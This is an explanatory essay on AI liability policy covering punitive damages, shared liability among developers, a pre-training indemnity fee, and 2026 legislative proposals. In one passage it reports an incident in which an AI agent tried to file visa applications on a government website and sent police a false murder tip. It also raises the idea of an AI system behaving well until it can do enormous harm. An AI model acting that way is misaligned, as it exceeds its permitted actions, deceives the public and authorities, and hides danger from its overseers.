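Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove after an AI accident. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. They would still be bound by the limits that the Supreme Court has found in the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages. In the other example, punitive damages limited to nine times the $10 million of actual harm would make the developer pay $90 million, less than 1 percent of the $10 billion needed.

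Weil notes that some precedents allow much higher multiples. In 1993, in *TXO v. Alliance*, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. This supports basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. But most of that potential harm would have fallen on the company that sued, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Congress might have more freedom to impose a fine payable to the government, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

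### Can a jury estimate the risk?

The award depends on two small probabilities that nobody can measure well. If a jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the $10 billion award would become $100 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise their estimates and reach widely different numbers. Companies might then find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

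Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury is better placed to make one than a regulator because it has seen how a particular system failed. He is right that regulators need an estimate too, but a rougher one is often enough. A jury has to set a specific sum in damages, while a regulator who requires live monitoring needs to know only that monitoring is worth its cost.

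Random errors in jury awards matter less if the company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer with $200 billion would still pay $10 billion on average. A developer with $5 billion would pay only $3 billion on average, because it would pay $5 billion at most when the jury awards $19 billion. If juries were accurate, it would lose all $5 billion. So unpredictable awards mostly weaken deterrence for companies that can't pay the full damages, which were already the hardest to deter.

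### Disasters without warning

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that punitive damages won't work if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. A developer that expects no smaller accidents also expects to pay no punitive damages. There could be no such accidents if an AI system behaves well until it has the opportunity to do enormous harm.

Some warnings also come without a victim who can sue. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes two incidents that Anthropic revealed in October 2026. One of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications on a government website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam, so the agent achieved very little. Without an injured person to sue, a court has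 no opportunity to consider what the same agent might have done elsewhere.

Anthropic seems to have found these incidents months later, while searching its agents' logs. A company that might owe $10 billion for what it finds has a reason to search less. The White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose known incidents immediately. Weil's proposal would need a similar rule, plus penalties for hiding incidents or destroying logs.

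A company could also prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a filter costs $10 million and halves the chance of smaller accidents, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. If courts kept awarding $10 billion, the filter would save the company $50 million in expected punitive damages. If courts noticed that the accidents had become rarer, they would award $20 billion, and the filter would save nothing. Research that halved both risks would save $50 million in either case. The formula therefore gives the right incentive only if courts keep track of how likely the smaller accidents are.

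Weil would limit punitive damages to cases where the cheapest further precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. This would remove much of the reward for cosmetic fixes. But a court would have to know which precautions reduce both risks, and AI researchers often disagree about that.

### Making rivals share the bill

Ben Gil Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* is the source of the proposal, described earlier, to make AI developers share any damages that one of them cannot pay. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this shared residual liability and modelled it on the state associations that make insurers cover a failed insurer's claims.

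Suppose five developers have $200 billion each and one of them causes $1 trillion of damage. Its victims could collect $200 billion today and the full $1 trillion under Friedman's rule, although paying it would ruin all five companies. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The five developers together could pay only about 6 percent of that.

The developer that causes the disaster loses the same $200 billion with or without the rule, so its own reason to take care is unchanged. But if the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, under the rule each of the other four expects to lose $20 million from this one rival's carelessness, or $80 million in total. That would give them a reason to inspect the rival and to share safety techniques they might otherwise keep secret. Friedman hopes it would also make them race less. But inspection requires access, and rivals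 that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law.

A developer's share of the bill would depend on how risky the developer was. Friedman suggests estimating this with a formula that includes its computing power and its revenue from AI. Both measure a company's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its safety staff might owe the same share. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that American nuclear operators once paid for government cover. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant.

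Friedman's rule would most affect an investor who owns shares in all five developers. A catastrophe that would destroy one holding today would destroy all five under the rule, so diversification would no longer limit the loss. The investor could also press every developer to take care. The rule would not apply to a venture fund's small startups unless they belonged to the scheme. If they did, a rival's disaster could bankrupt them, but the fund would still lose only what it had invested.

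### Charging a fee before training

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would cover claims from an AI disaster and charge developers for that cover in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size, measured by the computing operations used and adjusted for improvements in efficiency, would have to pay a fee for each training run. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm would cost $100 million to cover, and a precaution that halved the risk would save $50 million.

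A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10 percent of the group to call a model very dangerous and 30 percent do, that 30 percent earn a bonus. The method relies on people who hold an opinion tending to think it is more common than others do, so they expect their honest answer to be the one most likely to earn the bonus.

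Developers would have reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. Developers might then exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models, but Trout seems to think this would help counter any agreement among them to keep fees low.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Under the formula Trout recommends, known as quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want, so the scheme has to stop one company from posing as several.

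The fee gives developers a much clearer incentive than punitive damages do. It doesn't depend on a warning, a lawsuit or the developer's ability to pay. It could even charge for a disaster that left no government to pay claims, because it affects developers' incentives before anything goes wrong. Trout acknowledges that the fee can also be seen as a tax equal to the expected harm.

The fee rewards only the precautions that the survey can detect. If the experts estimate the danger of a typical model of a given size, careful and careless developers will pay the same. Trout allows for individual fees, but outside experts would struggle to judge precautions inside a secretive company. The developer also has less reason to monitor the model carefully after release, because it pays before training and the government then bears the loss. Insurers face the same problem when they cannot check on a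 customer.

| Proposal | When a company pays | Effect on a frontier developer's investors | Effect on a fund of small startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | After a smaller accident | They lose more in accidents the company can afford | Little, unless insurance is compulsory |
| Friedman's shared liability | After a catastrophe at any member | They lose money when a rival fails | None, if startups are not members |
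| Trout's indemnity fee | Before each training run | They pay even if they sell early or the company fails | Probably higher prices for using frontier models |

Trout's scheme would work best against an investor who hopes to sell before anyone sues. The fee comes out of money that investors have already supplied, so they cannot pass the cost on to the company's next owners.

### Should liability lead or fill gaps?

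Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 on the legal site Lawfare that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They doubted tort law could handle very large harms or change quickly enough. Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with the main problem, the risk developers impose on outsiders.

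Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and when supervising everyone would cost more than dealing with the occasional lawsuit. Regulation works better when companies cannot pay for the harm they might do, and when they are likely to avoid being sued.

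Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, and much of Weil's argument depends on this. He adds that regulators are good at requiring established precautions but poor at encouraging companies to invent new ones. Negligence law has the same fault, since a company can avoid liability by doing what careful companies already do. Strict liability rewards any precaution that works, even a new one, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

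For catastrophes, developers' inability to pay matters more than their better knowledge, because a company that knows exactly how dangerous its model is will still ignore most of a loss it cannot pay. Weil's punitive damages are meant to remove this obstacle, but they need warnings, solvent defendants and courts willing to award enormous sums. Cost is also a weaker objection to supervision at the frontier, where there are only a handful of developers. Inspecting thousands of startups would be much more expensive, so liability backed by insurance makes more sense for the ordinary harm they do.

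A regulator can block a model's release until the developer has better evidence, even if the regulator doesn't know how to make the model safe. Weil argues that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety. That is a good argument against relying on a checklist, but a temporary block could still reduce the risk.

The two sides are closer than the word "centrepiece" suggests. Weil wants legislatures to act because courts would take too long to establish strict liability and punitive damages. His insurance requirement would stop some releases before any harm occurred, and he calls it a hybrid of liability and regulation. He also accepts that some problems need policies other than liability. Developers might move abroad, where American judgments are hard to enforce, and governments that use AI are often immune from lawsuits. If one developer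 publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, and the leader then cuts corners and causes an accident, nobody could plausibly sue the developer that published the research.

Weil and the opponents disagree more sharply about the Price-Anderson Act, which the opponents suggest as a model for AI. Weil thinks the act's cap on what nuclear operators owe is reasonable if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He thinks a cap is wrong for AI because he wants developers to bear as much of the worst risk as possible.

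### What lawmakers were proposing in late 2026

The bills in Congress did more to specify who can be sued than to ensure that defendants could pay. The senators behind the Hawley–Murphy bill argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties could deter a startup that cannot pay damages, because a founder with no money can still go to prison. Representative Trahan's strict liability draft would do little to deter such a startup.

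Kahn warns that strict liability might discourage developers from releasing open models and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for any harm a customer's agent causes may prefer to run the agent itself.

On the day Trahan released that draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. After Democrats won both chambers in November, they began preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January 2027, but President Trump could veto anything they pass.

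Other proposals would limit liability, including the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported and the Ohio bill that would protect certified companies. In Congress, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill in June that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The ban would probably spare ordinary negligence law, which applies to every business, but it might block a state law creating Weil's punitive damages specifically for AI developers.

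The state laws already in place rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

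At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, so fines of this size will hardly affect its decisions. The reports could matter more, since insurers could use them to set premiums and juries could use them to judge what a developer knew. But the main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which is far more than most venture-backed startups earn.

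### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation. Developers would assess the risks of each new model and submit to outside testing and audits. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The law would limit how quickly AI could be used to improve itself and let the government control the pace of frontier development. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

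Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. Companies that followed the new rules could still be sued, and states could mostly go further than the federal law. Amodei says liability alone cannot ensure safety.

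Reasonable care is the negligence standard, so Amodei is rejecting the more demanding strict liability that Weil and Trahan want. He would also divide responsibility by fault, as Andreessen Horowitz proposes, which could leave victims without full compensation when a bankrupt startup is mostly to blame. But he would not let compliance excuse a company, which is a real concession because Ohio's bill would do nearly the opposite.

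The proposals also followed a dispute over a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei's November position on state law is therefore an improvement, but Congress would still have to turn it into a bill.

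Deutscher reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, and that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. The threat of damages rarely makes such a delay worthwhile for a company in a race. If the government could block a model, every American developer would face the same delay, so none would lose ground to an American rival by waiting. Investors would bear the cost immediately through a lower valuation, before they could sell to somebody who had not noticed the risk.
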